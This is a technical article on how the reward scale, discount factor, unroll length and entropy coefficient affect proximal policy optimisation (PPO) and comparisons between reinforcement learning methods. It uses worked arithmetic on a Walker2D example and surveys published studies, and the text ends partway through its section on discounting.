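# Reward scale, discounting, unroll length and entropy in PPO: how unreported settings affect comparisons between methods

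## PPO and where the four settings enter it

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler successor to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it trains a policy, the rule by which the program chooses its actions, by adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. It is still widely used. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues call it "particularly prevalent" in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), and researchers often use it as the baseline for new methods.

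PPO has a few dozen settings, four of which can change the results a good deal but get little space in papers. The reward scale is the factor by which the code multiplies rewards before the learner receives them. The discount factor (γ), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. The unroll length (K) is the number of consecutive steps the program collects from each environment before it updates the policy. The entropy coefficient (τ) is the weight on a bonus for keeping the policy random.

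### A walker that learns to run

In Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, the agent is the program that controls a flat, two-legged robot, and the environment is the physics simulation in which the robot moves. At each step the agent receives the state, here 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the body parts, and chooses an action, here six torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The simulation then advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward equal to 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, but ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian. A walker that runs steadily at 3 metres per second therefore earns about 4 per step and about 4,000 over a full episode.

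The policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For the walker, a neural network outputs the centre of a normal distribution for each torque, and training also adjusts the width. The agent draws its torques from these distributions, so it keeps trying slightly different movements and can learn which work better.

The discounted return from step t is rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of about 4 per step, the steady runner's discounted return in mid-episode is about 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. A second network, the critic, estimates this return from the state alone, and its estimate is V(s). The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. A torque that makes the walker stumble lowers later rewards, so it has a negative advantage even if the reward at that step is still 4.

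### One iteration of PPO

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it. It first runs the current policy for K steps in each of N copies of the environment, which gives N × K transitions, each a record of a state, an action and a reward. (Schulman and colleagues write T for the number of steps and use K for the number of passes over the data.) The code cuts the data every K steps, whether or not an episode has finished. If the walker falls midway, the environment resets and collection continues.

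Reward scale enters at this stage, outside the algorithm itself. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reconstructs the reference code from OpenAI's Baselines repository. For simulated robots, a wrapper around the environment divides each reward by a running standard deviation of discounted past rewards, clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10, and passes only this altered reward to the learner.

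Next the program estimates an advantage for every transition. PPO implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for policy-gradient methods. Its building block is a one-step surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic puts the present state at 400, the walker earns 4, and the critic puts the next state at 400 as well. Then δₜ = 4 + 396 − 400 = 0, and the step went as expected. If the walker stumbles and the critic puts the next state at 300, δₜ = 4 + 297 − 400 = −99. GAE adds up the surprises that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

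Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum stops at the end of the K-step segment, where the critic's estimate replaces the rewards still to come (bootstrapping). At λ = 0 only the first surprise counts, so the estimate has little noise but relies entirely on the critic. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, and over a complete episode the result is the discounted sum of actual rewards minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but does not need an accurate critic. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise about eleven steps ahead has half the weight of an immediate one.

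Lowering either γ or λ reduces noise but can add bias. A discount γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted policy gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas λ below 1 adds bias only where the critic is wrong. The discount also affects the size of the values the critic must predict. For the steady runner, the value is 400 at γ = 0.99 and 80 at γ = 0.95.

Learning then starts. The program shuffles the transitions, splits them into minibatches, and takes a gradient step on each, passing over the whole batch several times. Within each minibatch the reference code normalises the advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The quantity that PPO maximises is

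L(θ) = E[ min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ) − c₁(V(sₜ) − Yₜ)² + τH(π(·|sₜ)) ]

where θ stands for the parameters of both networks and E for the average over the minibatch.

The first term trains the policy. The ratio ρₜ is the probability of the recorded action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. When Âₜ is positive, raising ρₜ raises the objective, but only up to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20% more probable. Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so an action with negative Âₜ that has become more probable is still penalised in full. At the first gradient step every ratio equals 1, so the clip has no effect. From this, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) infer in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that how far the policy moves depends heavily on how the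 optimiser takes its steps.

The second term trains the critic by penalising its squared distance from a target Yₜ, which is the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier value for that state. In the third term, H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ sets the weight given to entropy relative to reward. Reward scale has no symbol in the formula, but it affects both Âₜ and Yₜ. Normalisation largely removes its effect from the first term but not from the second, where an error ten times as large produces a penalty a hundred times as large.

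PPO usually uses the Adam optimiser (Kingma and Ba, 2014) for its gradient steps. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the step almost unchanged.

In the reference settings for simulated robots, the program collects 2,048 transitions from a single environment and makes ten passes over them, each split into 32 minibatches, for a total of 320 gradient steps. It then discards the data, because they came from the policy before the update, and collects a new batch with the updated policy. A run of a million environment steps repeats this cycle about 488 times.

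| Setting | Where it enters | Baselines code, simulated robots | Baselines code, Atari | In the settings tables of the PPO paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Before the learner receives the reward | Running standard deviation, then clipping | Sign of the reward only (+1, 0 or −1) | No |
| Discount factor γ | Advantages and critic targets | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Unroll length K | Data collection; end of the GAE sum | 2,048 | 128 | Yes, as "horizon" |
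| Entropy coefficient τ | Third term of the loss | 0 | 0.01 | For Atari; the main text mentions that the first robot runs use no bonus |

### The training objective and the benchmark score

The steady runner had a discounted return of 400 and an episode total of 4,000. PPO computes its advantages from discounted returns, but benchmarks nearly always report the undiscounted episode return, which is the plain sum of an episode's rewards. For their robot comparisons, for example, Schulman and colleagues averaged the total reward of the last 100 episodes. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the same convention for Atari games and gives the sensible reason that it lets researchers compare agents with different discount factors on one scale. However, most of those agents were not optimising the undiscounted return.

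Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give a small example in which the discounted objective and the plain sum of rewards favour different choices. An agent can take a reward of 1 at once or a reward of 2 two steps later. At γ = ½ the later reward is worth only ½, so training drives the policy towards the immediate reward, even though its plain sum is smaller. A large enough γ removes the conflict in this example.

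Their second result implies that the usual update need not follow the discounted objective either. In the exact gradient of that objective, the contribution of step t carries an extra factor γᵗ, so decisions late in an episode count for less. Most implementations omit this factor and discount only inside the advantage. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In one of their examples, γ is 0, a single parameter controls the choice in every state, and the second decision offers a slightly better immediate reward followed by a large loss. The update gives the second decision full weight but ignores the loss, so the policy ends with a total of −99 where +99 was available. The policy also does as badly as possible on the discounted objective. The proof covers a plain policy-gradient update without PPO's clipping and repeated passes, so it cannot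 be used to predict what will happen with a particular walker. But it does rule out describing PPO as an algorithm that simply maximises discounted return.

It is better to describe the undiscounted sum of rewards as the goal and γ as a tool for reaching it, though too few papers do so to make this the standard description.

Schulman and colleagues' work on GAE uses γ to reduce noise in an undiscounted problem, and *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats the usual update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. Discounting can improve performance despite this bias. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained PPO without GAE on simulated robots, using five discounts for the critic, from 0.95 to 1. The best discount was always below 1, even though the goal was to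 maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards.

The other three settings also affect the score but are not part of its definition. Benchmark scores add up the environment's original rewards, even if the learner was trained on scaled ones, and include no entropy bonus. Unroll length is in neither the training objective nor the score; it changes only the data and estimates from which the policy learns. Researchers can therefore choose all four settings by whether they raise the final score, and two researchers who tune them with unequal care will get different scores from the same algorithm.

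Even when methods are scored by the plain sum of rewards, their ranking can depend on which episodes are averaged. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when scored by average episode reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when scored over the last 100 episodes. The first measure favours fast learning and the second favours final performance. The paper reports both, so readers can see that the ranking changes.

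### What makes a design choice hidden

A design choice is hidden if it affects the results but the paper does not report its value. This overlaps with what Engstrom and colleagues call code-level optimisations, which are changes to the training algorithm that appear only in the code or that a paper mentions as minor details. They list nine in PPO's reference code, including reward scaling. An ordinary setting such as γ can also be hidden if a paper omits it.

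Papers vary in how fully they report these choices. The PPO paper gives γ and K in an appendix but omits a small constant in Adam's denominator, which the reference code hard-codes as 0.00001. For Atari, the paper lists three passes over each batch, while the later Baselines defaults specify four, so someone who runs the code and cites the paper may unknowingly report the wrong number. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) avoids this problem. It tabulates all four settings for its two main PPO implementations and, where one of them relied on library defaults, gives the values read back from the trained models. The table also shows that one implementation normalised rewards and the other did not.

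Differences in code between implementations of PPO can have a large effect on scores. The ICLR Blog Track post compares a documented Breakout score of 114, from 2018 versions of Baselines, with a score of 409 from runs of the 2020 version done for the post. Many things changed between those versions, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much any one of the four settings contributed.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that when papers compare algorithms from different code bases, nobody can tell whether an improvement comes from the algorithm or from its implementation. Suppose a new method beats PPO on the walker by a fifth, but its code rescales rewards and the PPO baseline's code does not. The improvement could come from either the new method or the rescaling.

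## Reward scale

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c multiplies each policy's expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With c = 0.01, for example, returns of 4,000 and 2,000 become 40 and 20. PPO's results can still change a great deal, because the starting weights, learning rates and clipping thresholds of its two networks do not change with the rewards.

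### What the constant multiplies

The discounted return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it also grows by c, and so does the true value of every state. If the critic's predictions scale in the same way, the one-step surprise becomes

δ′ₜ = crₜ + γcV(sₜ₊₁) − cV(sₜ) = cδₜ

GAE is a weighted sum of these surprises, so it also scales by c and becomes cÂₜ. The critic's loss squares the gap between prediction and target, so it becomes (cV − cY)² = c²(V − Y)². *POISE* (2026) derives the same factor of c² for the critics of TD3, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and notes that this result applies only to the loss. The result does not imply that training follows a scaled version of the same path or ends at the same score.

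One reason for the warning is that a new critic knows nothing about the reward scale. Write the critic as V(s) = w·h(s), where h(s) is the output of the last hidden layer and w holds the output weights. Let U stand for all the weights in the lower layers. The gradients of the squared error are then

- for the output weights: 2(V − Y)h
- for the lower layers: 2(V − Y)w·∂h/∂U

At the start of training, V is close to 0, and w and U have the same random values whatever c is. Only the target Y has grown, so both gradients are about c times as large. Later, the critic has learned to predict values c times as large. The usual networks for simulated robots have tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so most of that growth has to come from w. The gradient for the lower layers has both the error and w as factors, so it can now be up to c² times as large, or a hundred times for c = 10.

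### What cancels it

Advantage normalisation removes c from the policy's part of the update, because c multiplies the advantages, their mean and their standard deviation equally. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a version of this for policy gradients that use normalised returns.

That proof involves no critic. In PPO the cancellation is exact only if the critic's predictions are also scaled by c, and at first they aren't. Suppose an untrained critic's outputs differ by about 0.1 from one state to the next. This is negligible next to the walker's rewards of about 4. With c = 0.001, the rewards are about 0.004, and the first advantages mostly reflect the critic's random starting weights. Normalisation then scales this noise up to the usual size of the advantages, and the policy trains on it.

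Adam also cancels c when a parameter's whole gradient grows by the same factor. If the policy and critic are separate networks, even the drift from c to c² does little harm, because Adam's running averages adjust to it.

### What does not cancel it

The reward scale c changes how far the critic's predictions have to move, but not the size of Adam's steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam moves each parameter by roughly 0.0003 per step at most. A critic with 64 tanh units in its last hidden layer has 64 output weights and a bias. Even if every unit output ±1 and every weight moved in the right direction, the output layer could change the prediction by only about 65 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.02 per step.

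The steadily running walker has a value of 400, and the critic needs at least 20,000 gradient steps to reach it, or 64 iterations of 320 steps. If the rewards are ten times as large, the value is 4,000 and the critic needs about 205,000 gradient steps, but a run of a million environment steps includes only about 156,000. If the rewards are a hundredth of the original size, the value is 4 and the critic could reach it within the first iteration. The differences are smaller in real training, because an early policy earns little and the target rises as the walker improves. But when the critic's estimates are far too low, nearly every action looks better than expected, and the advantages are a poor guide to which actions were better.

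In Atari implementations the policy and the critic usually share the layers that process the image, so c still affects the policy's update. Those layers receive the sum of two gradients, and normalisation has removed c only from the policy's. If the two gradients are equally strong at c = 1, then at c = 10 the critic's is ten times as strong at first and may become a hundred times as strong. Adam rescales the sum, so the policy's share of each step shrinks. A researcher could offset the initial imbalance by lowering c₁, the weight on the critic's loss, but c₁ would then have to change with the reward scale too.

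Value clipping, which the reference code includes and the PPO paper leaves out, has a threshold in the same units as the rewards. Engstrom and colleagues give the formula as

max[(V − Y)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − Y)²]

where V_old is the critic's prediction before the update and ε has the same value as in the policy's clipping, usually 0.2. Once V has moved more than ε towards its target, the second expression is the larger one. It no longer depends on V, so its gradient is zero and that transition stops training the critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out the mismatch in units: the policy's threshold limits a ratio of probabilities, which has no units, while the critic's threshold limits an absolute change in value. At 0.2 per iteration, a prediction needs about 2,000 iterations to climb from 0 to 400, but only 20 to climb to 4. The limit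 is a soft one, since updates for similar states also move the prediction. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and found that value clipping hurt performance at all of them.

Gradient-norm clipping is the third route. The reference code combines the policy and critic gradients into one vector and scales it down to a norm of 0.5 if its norm is larger. Suppose the policy's gradient has norm 0.3 and the critic's has norm 0.4. Their combined norm is 0.5, so the code leaves them unchanged. If c = 100 raises the critic's gradient norm to 40, the code multiplies both gradients by about 0.0125, which reduces the policy's gradient norm to about 0.004.

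Adam undoes most of the steady part of this reduction, but the reduction also varies between minibatches, so the policy learns least from those in which the critic was most wrong. The small constant in Adam's denominator, 0.00001 in the reference code, also shrinks the policy's steps. The walker's policy has about 5,700 parameters, so a gradient of length 0.004 comes to about 0.00005 per parameter, and the constant makes each step about a sixth smaller. At c = 1,000, each step is about two-thirds smaller.

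### Scaling and clipping rewards

The simplest remedy is to multiply all rewards by a constant chosen for the task. The researcher has to find the constant, but it stays the same throughout training and can be reported as a single number.

Return-based reward scaling, the scheme in PPO's reference code for simulated robots, estimates the factor from the data. The version that Engstrom and colleagues set out works as follows:

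1. Set a running sum R to 0 and start an empty record of its mean and standard deviation.
2. When a reward r arrives, replace R with γR + r.
3. Add the new R to the record.
4. Pass on r divided by the standard deviation of all the values of R so far.

For a walker that earns exactly 4 per step, R goes 4, 7.96, 11.88 and so on towards 400. Over a single episode of 1,000 steps its standard deviation is about 79, so the learner receives rewards of about 0.05 and the critic has to predict values of about 5. If the environment paid ten times as much, R and its standard deviation would also be ten times as large and the learner would receive the same 0.05. Anyone who multiplies the rewards by a constant before this step has therefore changed almost nothing. (The sum contains γ, so changing the discount factor changes the reward scale too.)

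The scheme divides by the standard deviation but does not subtract the mean. Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. A walker that receives a reward of 1 per step for standing should stay up, but if the code subtracts 2 from each reward, standing yields -1 per step and falling early to end the episode becomes the better choice.

The running standard deviation, unlike a constant, changes during training. As the walker improves, R takes larger values, so the same reward of 4 is scaled to a smaller number and the critic's old predictions become too high even where the policy has not changed. *Reward Inflation* (2026) deliberately increases the scale instead, in Q-learning, with a multiplier that grows during training. It notes that a constant rate of inflation makes the scale grow exponentially, so the values the learner has to estimate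 keep changing. Its agents also reuse old transitions whose rewards were scaled by earlier multipliers. PPO avoids this second problem because it discards its data after each iteration.

Reward clipping limits rewards to a fixed range, which can change the task. Suppose one route through a game collects a single reward of 100 and another collects two rewards of 1. Multiplying every reward by 0.01 changes the totals from 100 and 2 to 1 and 0.02, so the first route is still better. The usual Atari code keeps only the sign of each reward, so the totals become 1 and 2, and the agent learns to take the worse route. The clipping in the robot code is milder because it comes after return-based scaling and affects only rewards more than ten times the running standard deviation.

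Atari researchers accept the distortion because scores differ widely between games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives maximum scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball. Clipping lets researchers use the same hyperparameters for both games.

### Normalising the critic's targets

Value normalisation rescales the critic's targets rather than the rewards. The code keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, trains the critic's network to predict (Y − μ)/σ for each target Y, and converts each output back with V = μ + σ × output. The numbers the network has to predict therefore have a magnitude of roughly 1 whatever the reward scale.

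In plain value normalisation, the value network's predictions shift when the mean μ or standard deviation σ changes. If σ rises from 100 to 200 while μ stays at 0, an output of 4 that converted to a predicted return of 400 now converts to 800. PopArt, a well-known form of value normalisation, keeps the predictions the same by rescaling the output layer each time the statistics change.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C with and without PopArt on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling object. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that takes one gradient step per batch and has no clipped ratio. With the original rewards, A2C scored 0.993 without PopArt and 0.975 with it. With rewards 1,000 times as large, A2C fell to 0.002 without PopArt, about the level of random play, but scored 0.996 with it. With rewards a thousandth of the original size,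 both versions stayed near random play, so PopArt helped only with the large rewards. The failure with small rewards may come from the policy update, which PopArt does not change. Without advantage normalisation, tiny rewards give tiny advantages, and the entropy bonus can outweigh them.

DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, takes a different approach to large targets. It compresses them with

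symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

and converts the critic's outputs back with the inverse function. Symlog barely changes numbers near 0 but turns 100 into 4.6 and 1 million into 13.8. The rewards themselves stay as they were, so the agent can still tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 100.

The critic loses some accuracy when returns are random. If a state leads to a return of 1 or 100 with equal chance, its true value is 50.5. A critic trained with squared error on the compressed targets, 0.69 and 4.62, learns their average, which converts back to about 13.

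DreamerV3's second tool, percentile scaling, keeps a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each batch of returns. It divides the returns by this average only when the average exceeds 1. The threshold is there for sparse rewards. If almost every return is 0, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it would turn small errors into large training signals. Sullivan and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO's advantages, but they had to slow down the running average because a fast one could make returns fall to 0 on simulated control tasks.

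| Scheme | What it changes | Removes a constant factor c? | Can it change which policy is best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor | Rewards | No, it is such a factor | No |
| Return-based scaling | Rewards | Yes | No, for any fixed value of the divisor |
| Reward clipping | Rewards | Atari's sign version does | Yes |
| Value normalisation, PopArt | Critic's targets | For the critic | No |
| Symlog | Critic's targets | No, it compresses large values | No, but it can bias the critic |
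| Percentile scaling | Returns or advantages | Only while the range exceeds 1 | No |
| Advantage normalisation | Advantages | For the policy, once the critic has adapted | No |

### Two studies from 2020

Much of what researchers believe about reward scale in PPO comes from two studies of simulated robots. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) compared return-based scaling with a constant factor and with no scaling, in training runs of a million steps. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. The constant factor did as well as the return-based scheme, so the benefit came mostly from the size of the rewards rather than the running statistics.

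They suspected a mismatch between the rewards and the newly initialised critic. To check, they plotted the normalised advantages from early in training. The distributions were bumpy without scaling, as expected if the raw rewards dominated the advantages, and smoother with it. The change was largest on the three tasks where scaling helped most. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, and they left open whether a better-initialised critic would have the same effect.

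Their critic's unusually low learning rate may also explain some of the large benefit. It was 0.00002, a fifteenth of the policy's. If the critic had tanh units and used Adam, as is usual, its output layer could have moved a prediction by only about 0.0013 per step, or about 200 over the whole run, which is too little to reach a good walker's unscaled value of 400.

Hsu and colleagues also compared training with and without advantage normalisation, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The standard deviation of the raw advantages fell quickly and levelled off in some environments but rose gradually in others, so dividing by it effectively changes the step size during training, in a direction that depends on the task.

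Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a much larger study, using one program with more than 50 configurable choices to train over 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They sorted the choices into eight groups. Because choices interact, they drew random combinations within one group at a time and kept everything else at a base configuration close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning rate in every group.

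Each combination was trained three times with different random seeds. The score of a run was the average undiscounted episode return over all of training, and the score of a combination was the median of its three runs. Each individual choice was judged by the 95th percentile of the scores of all combinations that included it. This is roughly the best result a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

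The experiment on normalisation covered 2,000 combinations of settings per task, or 30,000 agents in all. Value normalisation was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Advantage normalisation made little difference, and gradient clipping gave a small gain at every threshold tested. The researchers were not sure why the scale of the critic's targets mattered so much, but suspected that it changed how fast the critic learned. They recommended checking value normalisation on each task.

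The Walker2d result conflicts with that of Hsu and colleagues, whose scaled rewards more than doubled the score on the same robot. It also differs from Engstrom and colleagues' result, perhaps because Andrychowicz and colleagues had switched off value clipping, as they suggest. Other differences could also contribute. Value normalisation subtracts a mean, which reward scaling does not. The base configuration also collected 2,048 transitions from 256 environments, only eight consecutive steps from each, so its advantage estimates depended heavily on the critic. The studies differ in too many ways to establish whether normalisation helps on Walker2d, but they do show that choosing the normalisation setting on HalfCheetah and reusing it on Walker2d can handicap a method.

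### Newer evidence on the critic

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) tested whether reward scaling works by helping the critic. It trained a plain policy-gradient method with 1, 10 or 100 gradient steps for the critic per iteration. Return-based scaling improved performance with 1 or 10 steps but had no significant effect with 100. The paper concludes that scaling matters little in methods that train the critic enough, and it includes standard PPO among them.

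This is the most direct evidence about the mechanism, and it matches the arithmetic for a slow critic. It also explains how scaling could double the score in one PPO implementation and do nothing in another. A hundred critic steps with a tiny learning rate can still leave the critic far from its targets, so a paper has to report both the number of steps and the learning rate before readers can tell whether its baseline needed scaling.

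Advantage normalisation has also been criticised. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues that advantages should shrink towards zero as a policy approaches the optimum, so that the updates fade out. Dividing by their standard deviation prevents this and turns small leftover errors into full-sized updates. In the paper's experiments, removing normalisation from a PPO-style method trained on mathematics problems left the training reward about the same and improved the score on held-out problems.

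The argument is sound for a policy that has nearly mastered its training tasks, but removing normalisation puts c back in the policy's gradient, so the balance between reward and entropy bonus again depends on the reward scale. This is less of a problem when every task gives the same fixed reward for a correct answer than when scores range from 10 to 89 million.

### Reward scaling outside the robot benchmarks

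Most of this evidence comes from a handful of simulated robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried reward scaling on a different kind of problem, for which theory supplies a good policy to compare against. The agent controls a genetic algorithm that solves OneMax, the problem of finding a hidden string of n bits when each guess is scored by its number of correct bits. At each step the agent sees the current score and chooses how many new candidates to generate. Generating more candidates makes progress more likely but requires more evaluations.

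The reward is the improvement in score minus the number of evaluations used. Each step uses about twice the population size in evaluations, and larger problems allow larger populations, so the rewards grow in magnitude with the problem size n. The scaled version divides every reward by n. For a 100-bit problem, this means multiplying by c = 0.01, which changes the total reward of a good episode from about −600 to about −6.

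The study trained PPO and a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which learns a value for each action and has no separate policy network. Each setting had ten runs of 500,000 steps. The table gives the average number of evaluations the best policy needed to find the string, divided by n, so lower is better.

| Method | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, original rewards | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
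| PPO, rewards divided by n | 5.53 | 6.40 | 7.41 | 8.04 |
| DDQN, original rewards | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, rewards divided by n | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| Policy from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| Near-optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

Scaling had almost no effect on PPO on the smallest problem and cut the number of evaluations by 4% to 6% on the others. DDQN gained more at three of the four sizes, and at n = 300 it overtook the policy from theory. This is probably because PPO normalised its advantages in all these runs, so dividing the reward by n could affect it mainly through the critic, whereas DDQN has no such step and is fully affected by the change. The entropy coefficient was 0 in PPO's default settings, so scaling could not have shifted the balance between reward and entropy.

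These figures overstate both methods' performance because they describe the best policy found at any point in training. With scaled rewards, the agents found their best policies early and then got worse. An earlier paper from the same project, *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), measured how often DDQN's policy came close to the one from theory on the 100-bit problem. Scaling raised this rate from 5% to 29% over all of training, but Nguyen and colleagues, who reuse those runs, report that it was only 9% in the last quarter.

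PPO failed differently with each reward scale. With the original rewards, it soon settled on choosing the smallest population in every state. With scaled rewards, it kept changing its policy, but when the researchers extended training to 2 million steps, it settled on the same poor policy. Return-based scaling, the default remedy on robots, brought no noticeable improvement.

Other settings had a larger effect once the rewards were scaled. With the original rewards, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 barely changed PPO's result at n = 100, from 6.67 to 6.64. After scaling, the same change lowered it from 6.40 to 5.97, close to the result of the policy from theory. A researcher who tested γ only on the original rewards would have concluded that it hardly matters here.

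Nguyen and colleagues then spent a week automatically tuning seven PPO settings, including the learning rate, γ and the entropy coefficient, with the scaled rewards. Training became steadier, but the best policies were worse than with the default settings on every problem except the smallest. The search covered 43 configurations and ended with γ = 0.986, so it did not reach the better results the researchers had already found by hand with γ = 1.

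## The discount factor

Nguyen and colleagues got a much better result from PPO on their 100-bit problem by raising the discount factor γ to 1, but on simulated robots Zhang and colleagues always did best with γ below 1. Both groups measured performance without discounting. The discount factor affects both what the agent is trained to maximize and how hard learning is, and the balance between these effects differs from task to task.

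### Part of the task or part of the algorithm

The usual mathematical definition of a task includes the discount factor γ. For example, *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) defines a task by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. Under this definition, changing γ changes the problem being solved.

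This reading is most convincing when delay makes a reward worth less. Money that arrives next year is worth less than money today, and an interest rate gives the exact discount. A risk of breakdown has the same effect. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing for good after each step, it is still running after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so its expected total reward is a discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Discounting also keeps the return finite in a task that never ends.

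The standard benchmarks have no such interest rate or risk. A metre that the walker covers in its eighth second adds as much to the score as a metre in its first. Andrychowicz and colleagues state that their real goal is the undiscounted return and that they treat γ as a part of the algorithm that makes learning easier. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) takes the same view of tasks that never end, where it measures success by the average reward per step. On this view, the best γ is the one that leads to the highest score, and it can differ between two methods on the same task.

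The second reading suits benchmarks better, but γ, unlike a setting such as the learning rate, can change which policy is optimal for the training objective.

### The effective horizon

Suppose an agent can choose once per episode between 1 point now and 2 points after k steps. Waiting has the higher discounted return if 2γᵏ > 1, which means k < ln 2/(−ln γ). This holds for k up to 13 at γ = 0.95, up to 68 at 0.99, and up to 230 at 0.997. Waiting gives the higher undiscounted score for any k that fits into the episode. With k = 100 and γ = 0.99, an agent that optimises its training objective perfectly will therefore take the 1 point and get half the available score, and more training won't raise it.

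The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still count. It also equals the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The weights decline gradually, so rewards past the horizon also contribute. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and rewards from that step on make up 37% of the value of a constant stream.

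| γ | Effective horizon, steps | Longest wait that pays in the example | Effective horizon for the walker, seconds | Noise in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.08 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 68 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 230 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692 | 8 | 22.4 |

(The last column gives the standard deviation of the discounted return if the rewards vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.)

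*Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trains agents to build formulas for predicting stock returns, one symbol at a time. In this task, γ changes what the agent should do, because a value below 1 gives less weight to scores that arrive later and so favours short formulas. At γ = 0.9, a score ten steps away has 35% of its full weight. The paper tested five values of γ from 0.5 to 1, and 1 worked best for both standard PPO and the paper's own method.

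### What a lower discount makes easier

Ignoring distant rewards is a mistake in principle if they count in the score, but it can still help because the agent has to learn from noisy samples.

For independent rewards with variance 1, the variance of the discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). Its square root is the noise in the table. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles this noise, but it adds little information about whether an action was good if the action affects the walker's rewards mainly over the next 20 steps.

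*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme example. With γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, PPO's mean episode reward rose from −15.7 to −3.9 over 819,200 steps. With γ = 0.99 and all other settings the same, it went from −15.2 to −15.4. The policy's entropy hardly changed at γ = 0.99, so the policy had learned almost nothing. The critic ended up explaining 92% of the variance in its targets at γ = 0.99, compared with 50% at γ = 0, so it was not the obvious problem. Perhaps each choice mainly affected its own reward, while the critic could predict much of the longer return from facts unrelated to the choice. There was only one run per setting, but the gap is large.

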